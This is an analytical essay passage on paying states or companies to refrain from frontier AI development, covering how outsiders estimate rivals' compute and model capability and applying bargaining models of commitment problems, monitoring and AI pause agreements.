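Horinger's estimated capacity is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity as the central estimate. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. An outsider can therefore misjudge a site's capacity by a factor of two and still correctly identify the larger of two sites.

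National totals are much less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities and put the total at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Estimates vary partly because the biggest tenant of Chinese data centres doesn't publish the accounts that a listed American company would.

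Satellites also miss rented computing power. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, China is renting the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign cloud providers this year, and could be renting 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* adds that providers do not publish any records they keep of this, and apparently do not share them with the American government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot know how China uses its computing power without information about the providers' customers.

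A payer could pay a candidate to leave a data centre empty while the candidate trained its model on machines in another country. The payer would then learn very little from a correct count of buildings.

### Tied scores and hidden models

Computing power is only an input to an AI programme. To find out what the programme has produced, outsiders usually test the models that companies release, and the results depend heavily on the test.

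In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks taken from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The best model often scores over 50 per cent on a new benchmark, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. On their own 206 difficult tasks, in fields from chip design to law, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 19.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4 per cent.

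Even a single index can hide a difference that matters. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that it lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A payer worried about automated hacking would care about different parts of the index than one worried about mathematical research.

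Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that these two earlier models averaged only 65 per cent on Epoch's work tasks. They explain that benchmarks can mislead because they often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train their models for the test. Many benchmarks also have defects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, judged one sound and three flawed, and could not get enough information about the other four.

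A test can also be too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores as 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. A model with full marks might be slightly or enormously better than the test requires, and its score would be the same.

Released models can also be weaker than the ones a company keeps. Kan and colleagues point out that safety filters lower the public scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by sometimes blocking tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A payer would probably worry most about cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale but reserved Mythos, a twin without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. Anyone testing Fable would underestimate what Anthropic's technology can do in those fields.

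Estimates also go out of date quickly. When Kan and colleagues launched their benchmark on 1 November 2026, the best model scored 12 per cent. By 26 November, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and two Chinese companies, the best score was 19.3 per cent. Diplomats who took six months to agree on a measurement would be bargaining over models no longer in use.

All these tests measure finished models, but paid restraint concerns a model that has not been built yet. Two analysts could agree on every score and still disagree about whether a programme will reach the frontier in three years. Honest disagreement is therefore likely to be more common over AI than over armies, whose soldiers and guns already exist.

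### What a proof demonstrates

A state or company could instead show what its best system can do. Mathematical proofs are especially convincing demonstrations because a computer can check every step, so nobody can pass off a wrong proof as correct.

*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove, within three days, a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Outsiders could not test the model, but the proof gave them a lower bound on its ability.

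A demonstration of this kind can also keep the method secret, whereas Japan in 1904 could not have shown the strength of its war plan without revealing it. In November 2026, physicists affirmed the computer-checked version of a proof by OpenAI's AI in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written version.

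A proof produced by an AI system doesn't show the upper limit of what the system can do. It also doesn't show how many other problems the system failed to solve, how much the work cost, how much people helped, or whether the same system could break into a power grid.

A proof also doesn't show whose system found it. A candidate state could rent a foreign model, use it to prove a theorem and present the result as the work of a national programme. Suppose a quarter of candidates have serious programmes, and all of these could produce such a proof. A proof then raises the chance that a candidate is serious from 25 per cent to 40 per cent if half of the others could produce one by renting, and to 77 per cent if only a tenth could. A payer would learn more by choosing a fresh problem and watching the candidate's own computers solve it.

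### When a government has to ask its companies

The models treat a state as one player with one set of beliefs. But companies run most frontier AI programmes and know the most about them, so a government negotiating over a programme may have to ask a company what that programme is worth.

Outsiders sometimes learn how Chinese AI companies are doing only through leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* uses a leaked transcript from DeepSeek to examine other Chinese firms' claims about their hardware. One is that the delivery company Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The Chinese government can presumably demand better answers than a newsletter can get, but it would still have to judge whether they were true.

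A company may exaggerate its progress to win subsidies or play it down to avoid regulation. Suppose a company knows that its programme has a 30 per cent chance of success but tells its government 60. With the values from the first example, the government sincerely asks for 60. The payer has the right figure, 30 per cent, and offers at most 45. A price between 30 and 45 would have suited both governments if the company's government had known the true figure. Negotiations can therefore fail because a company misled one government, even when the two governments are honest with each other.

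Paying the company directly would make this worse, because the company would have a reason to exaggerate to both governments. A candidate would do better to employ its own testers, who gain nothing from a high figure.

The payer's government has a similar problem. Its AI companies would like it to buy out a foreign competitor, so they have reason to describe the competitor's programme as advanced and dangerous. If the payer believes them, a deal becomes easier to reach, but the candidate can charge more to stop.

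### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that knowing more about their own programmes and their rivals' does not always make states safer. They model two states racing to build a powerful and risky technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has a capability, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, a disaster is worth 0, and the rival winning safely is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

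The chance that a state wins depends on its lead in performance:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state only a 52 per cent chance of winning, so luck matters a great deal. If m is 20, the same lead gives it an 88 per cent chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what happens when neither of two states knows either one's capability, when each knows only its own, and when both capabilities are public. If states do not know even their own capability, neither can tell whether it needs to cut corners on safety, so both are fairly careful. This is always at least as safe as when each state knows only its own capability, where weak states skimp on safety to keep up and sometimes one of them wins.

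When capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. A clear leader can be careful and stay ahead, but close rivals both cut safety to get ahead. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the slightest lead decides the race. If one state's capability exceeds the other's by 0.9 or more, there is no risk of disaster. The risk is 50 per cent if the gap is 0.45, and 90 per cent if it is 0.09.

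The formulas also give the average risk across all possible pairs of states. If capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.8, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capability, 37 per cent when each state knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both are public. Openness therefore raises the risk here, but it lowers the risk in less decisive races. Luck plays a larger part in those races, so close rivals gain less by cutting corners and soon become more careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which has a narrower range of capabilities, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6.

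The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, while it had 40 itself. The United States had believed Khrushchev's bluff and armed faster because of it. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed a real but narrow Soviet lead. The United States, which had not been hurrying, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret, built six bombs by 1990 and set off no race.

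The missile case fits the model less well than it first appears. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered that it was ahead, and fear of a hidden Soviet lead cannot explain that part. The cases show that the model's effects are plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and nobody could measure decisiveness or enmity in any of them.

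The model also leaves out bargaining and gives states no choice about what to reveal. But Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments could use transfers or shared technology to identify states that are far behind and keep them from racing. This is close to paid restraint, and the model implies that a payer should treat states that are far behind differently from those that are close. A state that learns it is far behind will probably lower its price, while one that learns it is close may raise its price and spend less on safety during the talks.

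### When proof endangers the state that gives it

Showing strength can also expose a state to attack or theft. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to show enough to assure other states that a government is keeping its promises, but not so much that they can use what they see against it, and often no level of monitoring does both. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

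They concern checking whether states comply with a deal, but a payer still deciding what restraint is worth faces the same trade-off. Suppose a candidate knows its chance of success is 40 per cent, while the payer thinks it is 20 per cent. With the same values as before, the candidate wants 40 and the payer offers at most 30. Inspectors could correct the payer's estimate, but they might also learn how to copy or sabotage the programme. The table gives invented figures for four levels of inspection, and the candidate's price includes the harm to its security.

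| Inspection | Payer's estimate | Payer offers up to | Harm to the candidate's security | Candidate's lowest price | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30 | 0 | 40 | No |
| Light | 25% | 37.5 | 2 | 42 | No |
| Moderate | 35% | 52.5 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Full | 40% | 60 | 25 | 65 | No |

Only the moderate inspection makes a deal possible. The light one doesn't convince the payer, and the full one does but causes the candidate more harm than the deal is worth to it. If the candidate's secrets were a little more sensitive, so that a moderate inspection did 13 units of harm instead of 10, none of the four options would work.

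Once the inspectors have left, the candidate has suffered the harm whether or not it is paid, and the payer could then offer 41. A careful candidate would therefore insist on agreeing before the inspection what it will receive for each possible finding.

The parties could also look for evidence that convinces the payer while revealing little else. Satellites already show a rival where the data centres are, so letting inspectors count the chips inside may add little danger. A supervised test reveals what a model can do but little about how it works. Access to the model's code and weights, the numbers it learned in training, would reveal far more, but an inspector who had them could copy the model.

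## When AI progress shifts power after the deal is signed

Even if inspectors could find out exactly what each side's AI programme can do, without exposing it to theft or sabotage, a deal could still fail because of a commitment problem. One side might expect the other to grow stronger and break the deal.

### War with nothing hidden

In Fearon's model of the problem, state A demands a share of a territory each year, and state B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory forever. Both states know that A would win a war with probability p₁ this year and with a higher probability, p₂, in any later year. Each values a share next year at δ times the same share this year, where δ is between 0 and 1. Holding the whole territory is worth 1 for one year and 1/(1 − δ) forever.

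From the second year, A takes as much as B will concede without a fight. War would then be worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B to B, so A can demand a yearly share of

x₂ = p₂ + c_B(1 − δ)

In the first year, A can offer B better terms to keep the peace, but it cannot offer more than the whole territory for that year. If B accepts, it can therefore expect at most

1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ)

If B goes to war at once, while A is still weak, it can expect

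(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B

Setting the value of war above the value of peace and simplifying gives Fearon's condition for a preventive war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

For example, let δ be 0.9, p₁ be 0.3 and c_B be 5. Holding the whole territory forever is worth 10, so war in the first year is worth 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2 to B. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.05.

| A's later chance of winning, p₂ | δp₂ − p₁ | B's share in each later year | Most that B can get from peace | Result |
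|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 2.35 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | War |

When p₂ is 0.7, the formula for x₂ gives more than 1, so A can take everything. B would settle for nothing because it would lose 2 by fighting. With these values, B attacks if p₂ is above about 0.39.

Both states would prefer a lasting compromise to this war. If A could commit to leaving B 40 per cent of the territory every year, B would get 4 and A would get 6. From fighting, B would get 2 and A at most 3. But B knows that A could take the whole territory from the second year on, and that nobody would stop it.

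The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over five years, at 0.08 a year, A can compensate B each year for the power B is about to lose, so there is no war. In the first year, A has to leave B 92 per cent of the territory.

B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. A would also rather avoid the war, so it may want to limit its own growth or share the gains. Fearon sees the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this.

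### Breaking the deal from either side

Under paid restraint, the payer may be the state whose power grows. If it keeps developing AI while the candidate stands still, it may eventually be so far ahead that it no longer minds whether the candidate resumes its programme, and it can then stop paying. This can happen even if the payer sincerely meant to pay when it signed.

A candidate that foresees this shift in power will want its money early, but early payment tempts it to break the deal. Suppose it needs 60 to build a frontier system and can raise only 40 itself. If a payer gives it 20 for the first year of restraint, it can afford to build the system it promised not to build. Paying in instalments limits what either side can lose at one time, but it works only while both still want the deal to continue for another year.

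The candidate might also resume in secret. Economists distinguish a hidden trait, such as how much a government wants a frontier system, from a hidden action, such as training a model in an undeclared data centre or North Korea's uranium enrichment under the Agreed Framework. A payer that doesn't know the trait can overpay even if it monitors the candidate perfectly, and one that knows the candidate's true reservation price can still be cheated by a hidden action.

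Better monitoring would expose secret work, but it wouldn't solve Fearon's problem, where B sees everything A does but cannot stop it. Monitoring deters cheating only if someone is able and willing to respond to violations.

### When the payment is a source of power

States often bargain over things, such as the Golan Heights, that would make the winner stronger in the next dispute. In 1939, Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid.

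Advanced chips and access to powerful models resemble those islands, because handing them over changes what the candidate could do if it broke the deal. Suppose a candidate has a 10 per cent chance of building a system that would do the payer 200 of harm, an expected loss of 20. Chips worth 15 would persuade it to stop, but if it later resumed work using them, its chance of success would rise to 30 per cent and the payer's expected loss to 60. Paying in chips is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the candidate breaks the deal is below about 8 per cent. If cash did not improve the candidate's chance of success, paying 15 in cash would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a breach was below 25 per cent.

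Fearon adds that this kind of war requires a concession that shifts power in one large jump. If states can trade territory in small enough pieces, they can adjust the terms as they go. An island is hard to hand over gradually, but a payer can deliver chips in monthly batches and stop if the candidate cheats. The candidate would keep the chips already delivered, though newer chips will soon make them less competitive.

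Modified AI chips might also make the payment less dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips with a built-in processor that supports verifiable claims about how their owner has used and will use them. Inspectors would test a random sample of the chips during production. Testing one in every thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised chip in a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

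Stealing a powerful model from a protected system might require only one compromised chip, far fewer than would be needed to break the rules on training a large model. A payer should therefore be more cautious about putting its best model on a candidate's machines than about supplying the machines. The candidate also has reason to be cautious, because a deliberate flaw in the processor could let the payer restrict the chips in ways the candidate never agreed to.

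### Whether the threat to restart lasts

In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) asks whether payments for not building nuclear weapons can last when nobody enforces them. In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, the book that contains this model, he recalls that after watching President Obama urge Iran to accept such a deal, he set out to prove that it would fail but ended up proving the opposite.

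The payments last because the state receiving them would start building weapons if they stopped. Suppose a state can build weapons this year for 100, and its rival would then have to concede an extra 40 a year from next year. With δ at 0.9, those concessions are worth 360 today, so building would gain the state 260. A payment of 26 a year, starting now, is worth the same. The rival would pay up to 36 a year to avoid the concessions, so any figure between 26 and 36 suits both sides, who split the 100 saved by not building. If the rival stopped paying in a later year, the state would build, and the rival would again face concessions worth 360.

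The rival need not pay if the state believes the rival would attack to stop the programme, or if building the weapons costs more than they are worth. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation* concludes that anyone explaining why a state built nuclear weapons must explain why the bargaining failed. One explanation, from a talk summarised in CISAC's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, is that the rival may not know what the state can build or what it has already done.

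Restarting may be harder than in this model for a state that has spent years outside frontier AI, because its researchers leave, its chips age and its companies lose experience. Suppose the cost of restarting rises by 32 a year, from 100 to 260 after five years, and then stays there. By then, restarting would gain the state only 100, so paying it 10 a year would be enough to keep it from restarting.

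A candidate that foresees this can still make a deal, but it will ask for much more at the start. The payer would have to pay about 55 in the first year, falling to 42 in the fifth, and then 10 a year. The early payments compensate the candidate for the bargaining power it loses by waiting. If the payer's legislature would approve no more than 40 a year, the candidate would do better to build now. Fearon's state A has the same problem when even giving B the whole territory now wouldn't make up for what B will lose later.

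The threat to restart is likely to last longer if the payer has paused too, because the candidate then has to catch up with a frontier that isn't moving. If the payer keeps developing, the candidate can copy much of what others have learned, but it may only reach a level the payer passed years ago. That would still worry a payer afraid of terrorists misusing the model, but not one that mainly fears being overtaken.

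The candidate also has a reason to give up some of its ability to restart. According to the CISAC summary, rising states sometimes benefit from making their own nuclear option more expensive. This may be because their rivals then worry less about secret building and can offer more for a promise of restraint. However, dismantling the programme also makes it easier for rivals to stop paying.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

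Even when both sides stop, the power to break the agreement can keep growing. In Gan's model of a voluntary pause, a leading country and a follower agree to stop developing frontier AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still, because it has less to copy as it gets closer.

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause. If the follower starts a secret programme after 24 months, it needs only 5.7 months to catch up, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

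Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out and restarts. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent. The faster a cheating country can catch up, the more the two countries have to spend on monitoring to keep the chance that high. Each gains 1.5 from the pause, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

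| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9 in this base case. If the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and so more valuable, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until at least month 31.8, when the model stops applying because the follower could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

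These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The model assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and that a country can restart as soon as it learns of cheating. A two-month delay in restarting brings the base-case date forward to month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but still started six months behind, no agreement could begin at the base-case monitoring cost. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the base case, though, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

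Fear of catastrophe can weaken the threat to resume racing, which holds the agreement together. In the scenario behind the model, racing from the start carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. If governments believed this, a leader that caught the follower cheating early on would rather keep waiting than join the race, so monitoring would not deter cheating. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

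Gan's model has no payments, but adding one shows where they could help. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of the control that a race would decide, the follower would gain less from pausing, and cooperation would last only until month 10.8. If the leader also promised the follower 0.2 at the end of the pause, provided that neither had cheated, cooperation could last until about month 19. If the follower could collect that payment while cheating undetected, cooperation would last only until about month 12. Late payment therefore works better against cheating, but the follower has to keep its side of the deal first and trust the leader to pay afterwards.

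### Promises about a future lead

Patell and Guest give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe before a large AI lead. First, if AI brings enormous economic growth, a penalty that looks ruinous today may be trivial to the government that later has to pay it. Second, a government's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or because so much power changes the leaders already there. If each new government has a 15 per cent chance of cancelling the payments, the payments have only a 61 per cent chance of surviving three changes of government.

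Concern for its reputation may do little to keep the stronger state to the deal. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if that seemed to benefit the country. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they can only do that if the stronger state still needs something from them.

A leader could instead offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it very difficult or impossible to threaten another state's survival. These could address the rival's fear of attack, but they wouldn't ensure that the leader keeps sending money. They think restraint is more achievable if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, since small reassurances might then be enough to prevent a war. If the rival expects to catch up, it also needs to trust the promise only until then.

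Both sides will also want to know how the agreement ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. It recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development safely.

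With only a fixed end date, companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Under paid restraint, a payer would also have little reason to make the final payment unless it wanted another deal. The paper proposes letting a country leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Of the 86 agreements in an earlier study, only about 28 per cent have shorter notice periods.

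### Whether broken promises matter more than secrets

The case for putting commitment first rests on how far advanced AI might shift power. If one country could use a superintelligence to outgrow the rest of the world or overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, nobody could make it keep its earlier promises. Its rivals might therefore have reason to attack before it became that strong, even if they knew exactly what it could do and believed that it meant well today. Spies and inspectors can reduce uncertainty about its capabilities, but they cannot enforce a deal once it is too strong to fear punishment.

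*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives historical reasons to take such arguments seriously. If hidden information causes a war, the fighting should reveal that information and make a settlement easier. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and by then the two sides usually understood each other's strength and resolve well.

In the standard model, a state that knows its opponent's minimum demand also always concedes it, because fighting would leave the state worse off. This fits poorly with the years before the Second World War. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. Powell argues that Britain then went to war because it had become surer of what he wanted and was unwilling to concede it. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote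 that he did not "see any way of accommodating him".

Powell still thinks hidden information was essential to the earlier part of that story. He argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over strategic territory alike. He also describes a separate cause of war, which arises when deterring an opponent forever costs more than trying once to remove the threat. Monitoring an AI agreement could create a similar problem. With δ at 0.9, monitoring that costs the two sides a combined 12 a year has a total discounted cost of 120. At least one side might then prefer a conflict that settled the matter at a combined cost of 90.

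Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of commitment problems and private information in a way that historical cases cannot. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had participants bargain with and without a commitment problem, and with and without private information when power was about to shift. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference. Quek also found support for the commitment result in Japan's decisions before the Pacific War.

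This supports the view that promises matter more when power is changing, but it doesn't show that secrets are harmless when power is stable. If a coming shift already leads many pairs to fight, hidden information may cause few additional fights. Laboratory participants also risk far less than governments do. In another experiment with shifting power, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated wars caused by the shift when the rising side made a large enough first offer. A nuclear war would be extremely destructive, so this is some reason to think that a generous early payment could prevent war between the leading AI powers.

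Private information can also cause a war over a shift in power that would otherwise have been peaceful. In Fearon's example, B accepts peace if A's chance of winning will rise to 0.35 and attacks if it will rise to 0.7. War now is worth 2 to B, while peace is worth at most 2.35 if the smaller rise is coming and at most 1 if the larger one is. If only A knows which is coming, B attacks when it thinks the chance of the larger rise is above about 26 per cent. When the rise will in fact be the smaller one, this war is a mistake that A wants to prevent, but B cannot rely on A's assurances because A would give the same ones if it expected the larger rise.

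Revealing the truth prevents war in this example only if the truth is reassuring. If B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of the larger rise, it keeps the peace, but proof that the larger rise is coming would make it attack. A government about to make a large advance in AI therefore has a reason to hide it, and its rivals have a reason to distrust its silence.

The more important problem probably depends on the candidate. A small state with only a plan for a frontier model is unlikely to change the balance of power soon, so the payer's main difficulty is hidden information. With a near rival, the two sides could agree on a fair price and still be unable to ensure that the stronger one keeps paying it.
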